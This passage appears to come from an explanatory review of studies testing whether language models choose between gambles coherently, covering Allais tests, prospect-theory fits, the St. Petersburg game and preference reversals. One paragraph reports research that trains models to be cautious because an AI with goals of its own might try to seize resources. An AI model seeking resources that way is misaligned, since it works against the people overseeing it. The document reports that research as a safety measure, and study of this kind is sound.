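Economists disagree about what to do. In 2024, McGranaghan and four colleagues showed that noise can bias the comparison of rates, and proposed asking people to price the gambles instead. They found no systematic common ratio effect in the prices. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that prices can mislead as well. Under some common assumptions about noise, a very wide range of average prices is compatible with expected utility theory. (Prices also bring in preference reversals, in which a person chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other.)

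Whether noise biases the comparison of rates depends on where it enters. In the example, it affects the value of each gamble as a whole. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider this a questionable picture of someone who follows expected utility theory, partly because it allows her to choose a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative. Suppose instead that only the value she puts on $4,000 varies from one occasion to the next. She takes the sure $3,000 whenever that value is below 3,750, because 0.8 × 3,750 = 3,000. She takes the safer option in the second choice under the same condition, because 0.2 × 3,750 = 750 = 0.25 × 3,000. The two rates are therefore equal, and the bias disappears.

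Nobody knows which picture suits a language model better, so a test that works under both is preferable. Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend the strong paired choice test. Under this test, a chooser prefers whichever option she picks more than half the time, and she passes if that preference is the same in both choices. The noisy chooser above passes, since 88% and 62% are both more than half.

On this stricter test, people still violate the axiom, but less often. An earlier survey had found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78% of 143 studies. Echenique and Tserenjigmid find it in 41% of the same studies, and the reverse effect in 7%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, each effect appears 10% of the time. One reason is that researchers traditionally used a narrow range of sums and probabilities, and the effect weakens outside that range. The claim that humans fail the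 Allais test is therefore a less reliable benchmark for language models than it sounds.

In Kahneman and Tversky's version, by contrast, the advantage of one option over the other is the same in both choices, so noise on the gambles as a whole leaves the two rates equal and produces A-and-D pairs as often as B-and-C pairs. A clear surplus in one direction is therefore evidence of a real violation. The total number of violations is still weak evidence, because the options are so close in value. If a risk-neutral chooser has a sensitivity of 0.01 per dollar, she picks the better gamble only 52% of the time when the difference in expected value is $9, and half of her pairs look incoherent.

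A language model is in one way an ideal subject for the strong test, because a researcher can put the same question to it hundreds of times in separate conversations. Twenty repetitions are too few, since an observed rate of 62% would have a standard error of about 11 points, and the true rate could easily be 50%. With a hundred repetitions, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

The order of the options needs to vary too. If the safer option always comes first, a model that always picks the first option will choose A and C and pass. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which tested models on choices between investment portfolios, found that such a bias emerges when the options are nearly identical. (The rule on which its models did worst has a confusingly similar name, independence of irrelevant alternatives. It concerns adding a third option to the menu, not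 mixing in a third gamble.)

### Two tests of older models

In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* gave text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, the Allais choices. The model violated the independence axiom in the opposite direction from people, becoming more cautious where they become more willing to take a risk (B and C in the table of pairs).

The direction is evidence against simple imitation, because the training data of any large language model contain many accounts of people choosing A and D, and a model that imitated them would choose the same way. But noise could produce the reversed pattern in a common ratio test. A chooser who prefers the risky option by 200 units and then by 50 picks it 88% and then 62% of the time, so she seems to grow more cautious as the probabilities shrink. The model is long obsolete, and the result is now mostly of historical interest.

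Puutio and Do ran a broader audit in 2025. They collected 1,600 completions from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a GPT "Mini" model and a DeepSeek model on four tests adapted from behavioural economics. Averaged over the models, the violation rates were:

- 36% for independence, tested with Allais-type lotteries
- 34% for consistency over time
- 33% for framing, where the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses
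- 32% for sequential rationality, tested by cooperation in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma

Puutio and Do call these patterns strikingly human-like and attribute them to the models' training to predict the next token. Neither conclusion follows from the rates. A model that chose at random would violate independence in half of all pairs, so 36% should be compared with 50% as well as with zero. A model with coherent preferences would also reach 36% if it picked its preferred option 76% of the time in both Allais choices (2 × 0.76 × 0.24). Human-like violations would mostly run in one direction, with A and D chosen together much more often than B and C, but an overall rate doesn't distinguish between the two directions.

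The last test is also a doubtful measure of rationality. Cooperating in the final round is a mistake for a player whose only goal is to maximise its own payoff, but a model need not have that goal. All four models learned to predict the next token, so comparing them can't show whether that training is the cause, as proposed. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off is more informative.

### Four axioms, with and without thinking

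In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared small open models with and without reasoning. They tested Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion parameters with thinking on and off, the reasoning and Instruct versions of Olmo 3, and two conversational Llama 3.1 models. Their tests cover the four axioms that together guarantee that preferences fit expected utility theory.

| Axiom | What it requires | How the test works |
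|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The chooser can compare any two options | The model sees each pair in both orders and must give the same answer |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | The model compares all three pairs from a set of three |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as one in between | The model chooses between a sure $20 and a p% chance of $30 (otherwise $10), as p rises from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and should switch only once |
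| Independence | Mixing in a third gamble leaves the preference unchanged | The model compares two gambles, first alone and then mixed with the same third gamble |

Some of the questions are not about money. In one of the transitivity sets, the model compares telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result.

Models complied with the axioms consistently more often with thinking on. Tak and colleagues took the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, which partly addresses the noise problem. When a model answers immediately with a single letter, its most probable answer is roughly the majority choice that the strong test requires. The gain from thinking is therefore unlikely to come only from less random sampling. But a model with only a slight preference can still change its answer when the options are reordered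 or reworded, which counts as a violation in the completeness test.

The independence test is much weaker than an Allais test. Its prompts instruct the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a question about preferences becomes one with a right answer. The example Tak and colleagues print is also too easy. Option A pays $30 with a 67% chance and $10 otherwise. Option B pays $20 with a 67% chance and $10 otherwise. A is at least as good as B whatever happens, so the risk-neutral chooser, the square-root chooser and the people who violate independence in Allais's gambles would all take it. A model that prefers B has misread the question or failed to follow the instruction. An Allais test needs a choice on which reasonable people disagree, between a certain prize and a chance at a larger one.

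The continuity test includes the same instruction about maximising money. The completeness and transitivity tests often omit it, so the gain there is better evidence of coherence. Even so, a model doesn't always treat these questions as questions about its own preferences. In one printed response, Qwen3-8B went back and forth over a choice between $20 and $30, then concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money.

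### From odds to decisions

Tak and colleagues also measured how the models respond to the size and probability of a payoff, this time without telling them what to maximise. Each model chose between a sure sum of $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with an expected value within 15% of that sum. A typical question would offer $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average.

With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal. Models without thinking often barely responded to changes in expected value. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar result from 2024, in which models chose almost completely rationally with written reasoning, but without it chose noisily and sometimes ignored the probabilities. The pattern also fits the two groups that Ge and colleagues found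 among their 20 models.

A coherent chooser can have a flat curve. The square-root chooser values any gamble of this kind at its expected value times the probability of winning, which is why a 70% chance of $100 is worth $49 to her. The most attractive gambles in the set have a 70% chance of winning and an expected value 15% above the sure sum, so to her they are worth 0.7 × 1.15, or about 81%, of the sure sum. She would refuse every gamble, and her curve would be flat at zero. But a curve that is flat somewhere in the middle means that the model sometimes gambles and sometimes doesn't, for reasons that have little to do with what the gamble is worth.

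Tak and colleagues then estimated how much weight Qwen3-4B gives to a stated probability, using a formula common in behavioural economics:

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

If α and β are both 1, w(p) = p and the chooser uses the stated probabilities unchanged. People usually overweight small chances and underweight large ones. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, for example, a 1% chance counts as about 7% and a 99% chance as about 95%.

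This kind of distortion can produce the Allais pattern by itself, even in someone who values money in proportion to its amount. With the same α and β, chances of 33%, 34% and 66% get weights of about 0.343, 0.350 and 0.568. In the first choice, A is worth 2,400 and B about 2,220 (0.343 × 2,500 + 0.568 × 2,400), so the person takes A. In the second, C is worth about 839 (0.350 × 2,400) and D about 858 (0.343 × 2,500), so the person takes D.

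With thinking on, Qwen3-4B weighted probabilities almost linearly and valued money almost in proportion to its amount. An agent with these preferences would choose B and D, so the measurements predict that the model would pass an Allais test, but in the uninformative way, by calculating expected values. Tak and colleagues did not test this prediction on Kahneman and Tversky's choices.

### Where the tidy picture breaks down

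Another test included a gamble with unknown probabilities, so its expected value could not be calculated. Each model could win $30 by drawing a red ball from one of two urns. The first held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the second held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most of the models nearly always chose the first urn, far more often than people do.

The ambiguity aversion that Tak and colleagues call strong may be very weak. With no information about the second urn, a risk-neutral chooser could reasonably treat the two bets as equal, and would then lose nothing by always picking the known urn. Raising the prize for the unknown urn to $31 would distinguish a tie-breaking habit from a strong dislike of unknown odds. The choice also doesn't violate any axiom by itself, because a chooser who suspects that the second urn has few red balls should avoid betting on red there. She would violate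 one only if she also preferred the known urn for a bet on black, since red and black can't both have a chance below one half.

Olmo 3 Instruct chose largely based on the order in which the options appeared, which made it the only model that seemed neutral between the urns on average.

Prices were less coherent than choices. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, for the most it would pay for everyday items such as a mug and the least it would accept to sell them. On average, it would pay up to $7.89 but accept as little as $5.17. People usually show the opposite gap, asking more to sell something than they would pay for it. The model's gap is costlier, because a trader could sell it the items and buy them back at an average profit of $2.72 each. Describing the item for sale as an unwanted purchase or as a gift that somebody else wanted to buy did not close the gap. The same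 model also required less extra money for waiting longer, which makes no sense as a time preference. Qwen3-8B didn't have that problem.

### What a frightened prompt does

Tak and colleagues next tried to give the models emotions in two ways. In one, they prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling an emotion such as fear. In the other, they kept the prompt the same and added a vector, a fixed list of numbers associated with the emotion, to the model's internal activations as it generated text.

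Under the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled at any of the odds tested. Softening the wording to mild fear made no difference. The model also refused every coin toss between a gain and a loss, even when the gain was much larger. An anger prompt led it to take gambles worth less than the sure sum. The fear vector had a more gradual effect, making the model more cautious but still responsive to the size of the payoff.

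The axiom scores fell only modestly under either method, which does not suggest a collapse of rationality. Refusing every gamble is a coherent policy, and over this range it is also the square-root chooser's policy. The model was following the prompt. In a printed example from the larger Qwen3, the working begins with a statement that the user wants the model to pretend to be a frightened human, followed by the question of what such a person would choose. The role-play in Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment probably had a similar effect on reflection items.

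The fear prompt does show that the model's risk neutrality is easily changed. People asked to act frightened for a moment normally stay about as cautious with money as they were before, at least when real money is involved. Qwen3-4B's risk neutrality is better described as its default when the prompt doesn't suggest another attitude. Testing a model with a bare question may therefore not predict its choices when it is deployed with a long prompt that describes a cautious adviser or a bold trader.

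### An Allais test that reasoning models haven't had

There still seems to be no published Allais test of current reasoning models that uses unfamiliar numbers, gives no instruction to maximise money and repeats each choice often enough to apply the strong test. Unfamiliar numbers matter because a model may recognise Kahneman and Tversky's and give the answers it has learned to regard as consistent.

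This would show up in an altered version where D is a 35% chance of $2,500 and the other options are unchanged. D then offers a larger prize than C and a higher chance of winning, so everyone should choose it, and choosing A and D no longer violates the independence axiom. A model that chooses A and has learned that C is the consistent choice after A will pick C, the worse gamble.

Varying the sure sum would reveal more than a single pair of choices. A test could replace $2,400 with a sum x in both questions and ask them for many values of x. The first choice is then x for certain against a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of x and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is a 34% chance of x against a 33% chance of $2,500. Independence requires the model to switch at the same x in both. The switching point is 0.33 × 2,500 / 0.34, or about $2,426, for a risk-neutral chooser and about $2,355 for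 the square-root chooser. A model that switches near $2,426 in both versions is choosing by expected value. A model that switches at the same lower sum in both is consistently risk-averse, a pattern that none of the tests above has yet found in a reasoning model's default behavior.

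## Choosing by expected value

Reasoning models usually take whichever gamble pays more on average. The broadest evidence comes from Ge and colleagues, who gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They compared both groups' choices with those of *economicus*, their risk-neutral chooser.

### Three pairs of gambles

The study uses only three pairs:

| Pair | Option A | Average payoff | Option B | Average payoff |
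|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | $33.00 | 34% chance of $96 | $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 for certain | $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | $0.70 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.80 |

Each pair also appears with losses in place of gains, so the second pair becomes an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. *Economicus* chooses A, A and B when the amounts are gains, and the other option in each pair when they are losses.

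Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble classic ones without copying them, to make it harder for the models to recall a standard answer. But their first pair is exactly Kahneman and Tversky's second Allais choice with the sums divided by 25. The study leaves out the choice that Kahneman and Tversky paired with it, so it can't test the independence axiom.

The models saw each pair in two forms. One stated the probabilities. The other listed 20 or 100 random past payoffs from each gamble, and the model had to work out how good the gamble was. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options, and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. This made 324 versions per model, 288 of them with lists of past payoffs. The researchers asked each version ten times.

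### Reasoning models, conversational models and people

For every version, Ge and colleagues recorded how often a model picked a given option, then correlated these rates with the choices of *economicus*. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Chooser | Correlation with *economicus* |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.86 to 1 |
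| Conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5) | below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

Choices correlated above 0.8 between any two models in the same group, but typically at about 0.6 or less between models from different groups. The open models split in the same way, and the split persisted across two rewordings of the opening instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash can run with thinking on or off, so its place among the conversational models may depend on the setting. Neither group chose much like people, though Claude Haiku came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

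The 0.14 for people is weak evidence of how they choose in general, because Ge and colleagues picked gambles that bring out departures from expected value. Two of the pairs also have nearly equal expected values. Choosing the gamble with the lower expected value costs 36 cents on average in the first pair and 10 cents in the third. Only the second pair has a large difference, $500.

Reasoning models made nearly the same choices whichever option came first. The order strongly affected conversational models, as did whether the sums were gains or losses. Both effects were weaker in people, which Ge and colleagues found surprising.

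People's apparent consistency may have more to do with the scoring than with the people. The study treats all 360 participants as a single chooser. If half of them always choose A and half always choose B, the group gets perfect consistency scores, just as someone flipping a coin would, because it chooses A half the time whatever the order or framing. Disagreement between participants may therefore explain part of their measured consistency.

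Another flaw in the framing score is that it counts a chooser as consistent only if she switches options when gains become losses. But a cautious person who takes a certain $3,500 over an 80% chance of $5,000 should also take a certain loss of $3,500 over an 80% chance of losing $5,000, since the certain loss is both smaller on average and less risky. She takes the certain option both times and gets the lowest possible score for that pair. *Economicus* gets the highest possible score, so the score partly measures risk neutrality. The order score doesn't have this problem and is the better evidence that reasoning models choose more coherently.

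Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to *economicus*, but asking for a mathematical one often undid some of the improvement. The prompts put the letter before the explanation, so a conversational model that follows them chooses before it starts on the mathematics. Four of the seven reasoning models hardly changed their choices, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think did change theirs, so Ge and colleagues overstate the case when they call reasoning models insensitive to explanations.

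### Different preferences or steadier choices?

A correlation can't show why two choosers differ. One might dislike risk more, misjudge small probabilities, or choose less reliably. To separate these, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between gambles. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, it says:

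value = w(p) × x^σ

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

P(choosing A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

- σ is the curvature. At 1, the chooser values money in proportion to its amount. Below 1, each extra dollar matters less.
- γ is the probability weighting. At 1, the chooser uses the stated probabilities unchanged. Below 1, she gives small chances too much weight.
- β is the fitted decisiveness, like the noisy chooser's sensitivity in the Allais tests. It runs from almost 0 (random choice) to 1,000.

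Gains and losses each have their own β. These are the estimates for gambles with stated probabilities:

| Chooser | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 |
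| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

Apart from GPT-4.1's probability weighting, the first two columns barely vary. The reasoning models stand out only in the last two.

Decisiveness alone can greatly change how often a chooser picks the option she values more. For a chooser with GPT-5.1's curvature and weighting, option A in the first pair is worth 0.350 and option B 0.346, with payoffs measured as fractions of $100. She picks A about 99% of the time with a β of 1,000, about 71% with a β of 200, and about 53% with a β of 30, although her attitude to risk is the same in all three cases.

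If the estimates are right, reasoning models have roughly the same preferences as conversational models but act on them more reliably. Three pairs of gambles are too few to establish even that. A curvature of 0.87 with a weighting of 0.81 leads to the same choice in all three pairs as a curvature of 1.33 with a weighting of 1.16, even though a curvature below 1 means that each extra dollar is valued less than the last and a curvature above 1 means that it is valued more. Ge and colleagues report a 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35 for GPT-5.1's curvature, which excludes their own estimate of 0.87. For people, the interval runs from 0.32 to 3.59. A second version of the theory fits the human choices about as well with a curvature of 0.04, which would mean extreme risk aversion. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise.

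Low fitted decisiveness may not mean random choice either. A model that always picks the first option is predictable, but the formula has no term for order, so the resulting mixture of As and Bs counts as noise. This would explain why the conversational models have a much lower β even though they usually gave the same answer when a question was repeated. The study does establish that irrelevant features such as order sway conversational models but mostly not reasoning models. This difference in coherence could exist without any difference in attitude to risk.

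### Learning from a list of past payoffs

The description-history gap is the difference between a model's choices when a question states the probabilities and its choices when the question lists past payoffs instead. Ge and colleagues adapted the idea from research on people. As Horowitz and Plonsky explain in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), people who learn about a gamble by experience tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. According to prospect theory, people who read the probabilities tend to act as if rare events were more likely than they are. Limited experience could produce part of this difference, since 20 draws from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning contain no win about 12% of the time.

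When given lists of payoffs, every frontier model (the leading commercial systems and DeepSeek's) became less like *economicus*. The change was large for the conversational models, modest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

The lists give better evidence of risk neutrality than the stated probabilities do. Random draws produce 24 different pairs of lists, and these slightly different gambles narrow down the parameters far more than the three gambles with stated probabilities can. For the three frontier reasoning models, the estimated curvature is between 0.98 and 1.01 and the estimated weighting is between 0.99 and 1.00. These models seem to have counted the payoffs, calculated the averages and chosen the list with the higher average.

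Open reasoning models did much worse. Ge and colleagues describe nearly all of these models' gaps as dramatic, which contradicts the paper's summary that reasoning models behave similarly in both forms. They plot the gaps without giving numbers, but the fitted decisiveness for gains gives some idea of the contrast. It fell from 1,000 to 460 for GPT-5.1 and from 1,000 to 7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which made the Qwen model's choices not much more reliable than a conversational model's. Olmo-3-7B-Think stayed at 1,000 but gave small chances too much weight (γ = 0.71), so it chose decisively but didn't follow expected value. The larger open models stayed closer to *economicus*.

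The limit on response length may have contributed. Ge and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens and discarded any that contained no valid choice. A small reasoning model can easily use that many tokens counting through two lists of 100 payoffs. If that happened, the remaining responses would over-represent short ones. Their error estimates assume about 20 valid responses per condition, which suggests that they discarded few overall, but they don't report counts for each model.

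### Which part of the training matters?

Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the two groups. They compared reasoning and conversational versions of the same open models on gambles with stated probabilities, and the reasoning version was far more decisive in every comparison. For gains, β rose from 57 to 1,000 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 56 to 726 in Qwen3-30B and from 215 to 1,000 in Olmo-3-7B.

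Unlike the other version, the reasoning version also writes out its working before it answers. That alone may be enough to make a model follow expected value closely, since Tak and colleagues got Qwen3-4B to do so just by turning its thinking on.

The table shows the fitted decisiveness of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models saved after each training stage, with the value for gains before the slash and the value for losses after it.

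| Olmo-3-7B version | Stated probabilities | Lists of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 / 509 | 22 / 11 |
| Think, after preference tuning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 824 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 309 / 130 | 1.4 / 0.01 |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 320 / 142 | 2.9 / 0.07 |
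| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 215 / 121 | 4.8 / 1.3 |

These figures led Ge and colleagues to suspect supervised fine-tuning rather than the two later stages. That is a fair reading of the Think model's results for stated probabilities. But the model's decisiveness for gains had already reached the maximum after fine-tuning, and its decisiveness for losses had reached it after preference tuning. Reinforcement learning could not raise either figure further, so its lack of effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

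The results for lists of payoffs fit the paper's interpretation less well. Decisiveness for gains jumped from 22 to 1,000 at the preference-tuning stage, and the error of the fitted model fell from 0.097 to 0.015. The 32-billion-parameter Think model changed in the same direction, from 418 to 1,000. Two models are too few to call this systematic, but the jump is the largest change in the table, and it came after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then brought no clear further improvement in either model.

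The Instruct results point instead to the later training in answering briefly. Instruct was fine-tuned from the Think model in the first row, which was already highly decisive when the question stated the probabilities. After the fine-tuning on direct answers, decisiveness dropped to 309 for gains and 130 for losses, perhaps because the model stopped writing out the calculation. Making the Think model answer without any working would test this.

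Even if Olmo's tendency to calculate averages comes from supervised fine-tuning, it may still originate in reinforcement learning. Olmo could have learned it from the worked examples of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

### When caution counts as a mistake

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, deliberately train models to be cautious, and their target shows how badly a comparison with *economicus* handles caution. They use constant absolute risk aversion, under which a chooser values a sum x as

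u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

and is equally cautious about a given gamble however much money she already has. She would swap an even chance of $100 for any certain sum above about $38, but she would still take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

This chooser is coherent. On the gambles that Ge and colleagues describe with probabilities, she would choose B in all three gain pairs, and B, B and A in the three loss pairs. She differs from *economicus* in two of the six choices. Her correlation with it is 0.45, in the same range as the conversational models', and her framing score is one third.

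Dhoot and colleagues want such a model because an AI system with goals of its own might try to seize resources, and a cautious one would be easier to pay off. It would prefer a modest certain payment to a small chance of a fortune. They described the cautious character in a set of first-person statements and trained four open models to behave as if those statements were always in the prompt. Two models from Google's Gemma family came close to behaving like a model with the statements actually in its prompt, while two Qwen models improved much less. The degree of caution was harder to get right, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested gambles near its intended switching point.

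Models can also be cautious without special training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports risk aversion in all twelve models tested, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models chose between investment portfolios and had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't write out any working. One question offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies) of 10%, or an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The question states both expected returns, so the models' caution can't come from an inability to calculate them. Perhaps the mention of portfolios prompts models to follow the usual advice about limiting risk, whereas they treat a bare gamble with probabilities as an exercise.

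Expected value also gives no guidance when two options have the same average. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, required OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o to choose between such options. Both took the risk-free option every time, and o3's explanation described this as a natural tie-breaker. As with the two urns, slightly increasing the risky option's prize would show whether the models avoid risk only to break ties.

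### A game with an infinite expected value

Some gambles make expected value look absurd as a guide. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n, and the prize is then $2^n, so every possible toss adds exactly $1 to the expected value:

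1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + … = ∞

A risk-neutral player should therefore pay any price to play. At a price of $1 million, she would lose money unless the first 19 tosses were all tails, which happens about once in 524,000 games. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) says that few people would pay more than $20.

Daniel Bernoulli's answer, published in 1738, was to use expected utility and value each sum by its logarithm. The total is then finite, as *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) shows:

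1/2 × ln 2 + 1/4 × ln 4 + 1/8 × ln 8 + … = 2 ln 2

Since 2 ln 2 = ln 4, a player with logarithmic utility and no other money would value the game as much as a certain $4. A player with square-root utility would value it at about $5.83.

Bernoulli's solution works only for this game. If the prizes grow much faster, so that their logarithms double each time, the expected utility is infinite again. Dhoot and colleagues' cautious chooser avoids the problem because no prize, however large, can raise her utility above zero. She would pay $7 for the original game, whatever her wealth.

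A player who doesn't dislike risk can also have a good reason to pay little, because nobody could pay out the largest prizes. If the game stops after 20 tosses and pays $2^20 (about $1 million) when none of them is heads, the 20 possible tosses for the first heads contribute $1 each to the expected value and the final prize adds another $1, for a total of $21.

### What 28 models would pay

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a game. They then changed the game or told the model how much money it had. In a separate run, they asked for the game's expected value before asking for a bid. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting for how random the output is). The table shows how many models' bids followed expected value as far as the question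 allowed.

| Version | Bid that follows expected value | Asked for a bid only | Asked for expected value first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | Infinite | 2 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| At most 20 tosses | $21 | 26 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| 100 plays with $10,000 to spend | $100 a play | 13 of 28 | 22 of 28 |
| Total wealth of $100 or $10,000 | All of it | 13 of 28 | 19 of 28 |

(In the modified games, the counts may include a few models that gave an infinite or impossible bid.)

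Most models that follow expected value in the 20-toss game stop following it in the original game. Miscalculation doesn't explain this, because Huang and colleagues included only models that could work out the expected value correctly. Even right after calculating it, 23 of the 28 models gave a finite bid. The median bid for the original game was $10.

Limited funds or the declining value of extra money could justify a low bid, but neither explains bidding less for the original game than for the 20-toss game. The original pays at least as much however the coin lands, and more if the first 20 tosses are all tails. Anyone who would pay $21 for the shorter game should therefore pay at least $21 for the original, whatever their attitude to risk. Yet at least 11 of the 28 models must have bid $10 or less for the original and more than $10 for the shorter game. Those bids are incoherent, unlike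 the cautious chooser's low bids of $7 for both games.

More likely, the models recall what people usually say about a famous puzzle, and calculate when the puzzle is changed enough to have a finite answer. The prompt may have contributed by asking for "a specific number in dollars" and offering 10, 20 and 100 as examples, which discourages an infinite bid and suggests the kind of sum the models gave. But the median bid was still $10 or $20, depending on the temperature, with the prompt that asked for the expected value first and had no such examples.

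Huang and colleagues conclude instead that the models lack human-like ways of deciding. They count a model as human-like in the 20-toss game only if it bids less than it did for the original game. They took this standard from earlier research and did not test people on the same questions. The standard is also stricter than coherence requires, since a player can consistently be willing to pay $5 for either game.

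The study can't show whether reasoning models depart from expected value for a good reason. Thinking was off wherever possible, and only o3 and Grok-4 ran with a medium amount of reasoning. The study included none of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested. The models also had to answer with only a number, so they didn't explain their bids.

The absurd advice returned when the prompt mentioned money. Huang and colleagues told the models that they had $100 or $10,000, and 13 of the 28 offered all of it, nearly all of it, or an infinite sum. A player who stakes $10,000 on this game gets it back only if the first 13 tosses are all tails, a chance of 1 in 8,192. A player with $10,000 who followed Bernoulli's rule would pay about $14.

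## Consistency when the same choice is asked in another way

Ge and colleagues asked models to choose between gambles, while Huang and colleagues asked how much a model would pay to play one. A chooser with a stable ranking should reveal the same ranking either way. The square-root chooser, for example, values a 70% chance of $100 at $49, so she would choose any certain sum above $49 over it, sell it at any price above $49, and rank it between a certain $48 and a certain $50. Decision theorists call this requirement procedure invariance. It allows any attitude to risk, as long as that attitude stays the same across choosing, pricing and ranking.

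### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often violate procedure invariance. They used pairs of bets in which one offers a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize, such as:

- Safer bet: an 80% chance of $5.
- Riskier bet: a 20% chance of $20.

In a typical preference reversal, a person chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose both bets are worth $4 on average, but she values the safer one at $4 and the riskier one at $6. A trader could sell her the riskier bet for $6, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $4. She would end up with no bet and $2 less.

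The best-known explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to whatever is in the same units as their answer. A price is in dollars, so the size of the prize matters more when people set a price than when they choose. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) cites experiments from 1990 that found this difference.

If the explanation is right, asking for a value in units of probability should favour the safer bet. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) tested this on people. Participants valued the riskier bets more highly on average when they answered in money, but the safer ones more highly when they answered with a probability, which matched their choices. The paper explains this differently, by how easily people can compare each bet with a price, and the result fits both explanations.

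A model that calculates expected values should not show preference reversals, since both bets have an expected value of $4 whether it is asked to choose between them or price them. Testing for reversals therefore helps show whether a model that calculates when choosing also does so when pricing.

### Four models choose and set prices

An experiment posted online in 2026 gave bets like these to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It was preregistered, meaning that its plan was recorded before the data were collected. It used 28 pairs of bets, with one safer and one riskier bet in each pair. In some pairs the two bets had nearly equal expected values, and in others one bet's was modestly higher. The experiment also included eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better, to check that the models could compare bets at all.

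For each pair of bets, a model chose one in one call and gave selling prices for the safer and riskier bets in two separate calls, with no memory of the other calls. The author repeated each question ten times in each of three prompt formats, at the model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

Let p be the share of calls that choose the safer bet, and q the chance that a price given for the safer bet is higher than a price given for the riskier one, with ties counted as half. Then:

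inconsistency rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term covers the usual human pattern of choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher. The second covers choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher. Inconsistency is at least |p − q|, the disagreement left when choices and price comparisons are matched as favourably as possible.

Suppose a model chooses the safer bet in 8 calls out of 10. It prices the riskier bet higher 60% of the time and the safer bet higher 30% of the time, with ties in the remaining 10%. Then p = 0.8 and q = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The inconsistency rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59, and the lower bound is 0.45.

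These are the averages across the four models in the main prompt format:

| Measure | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
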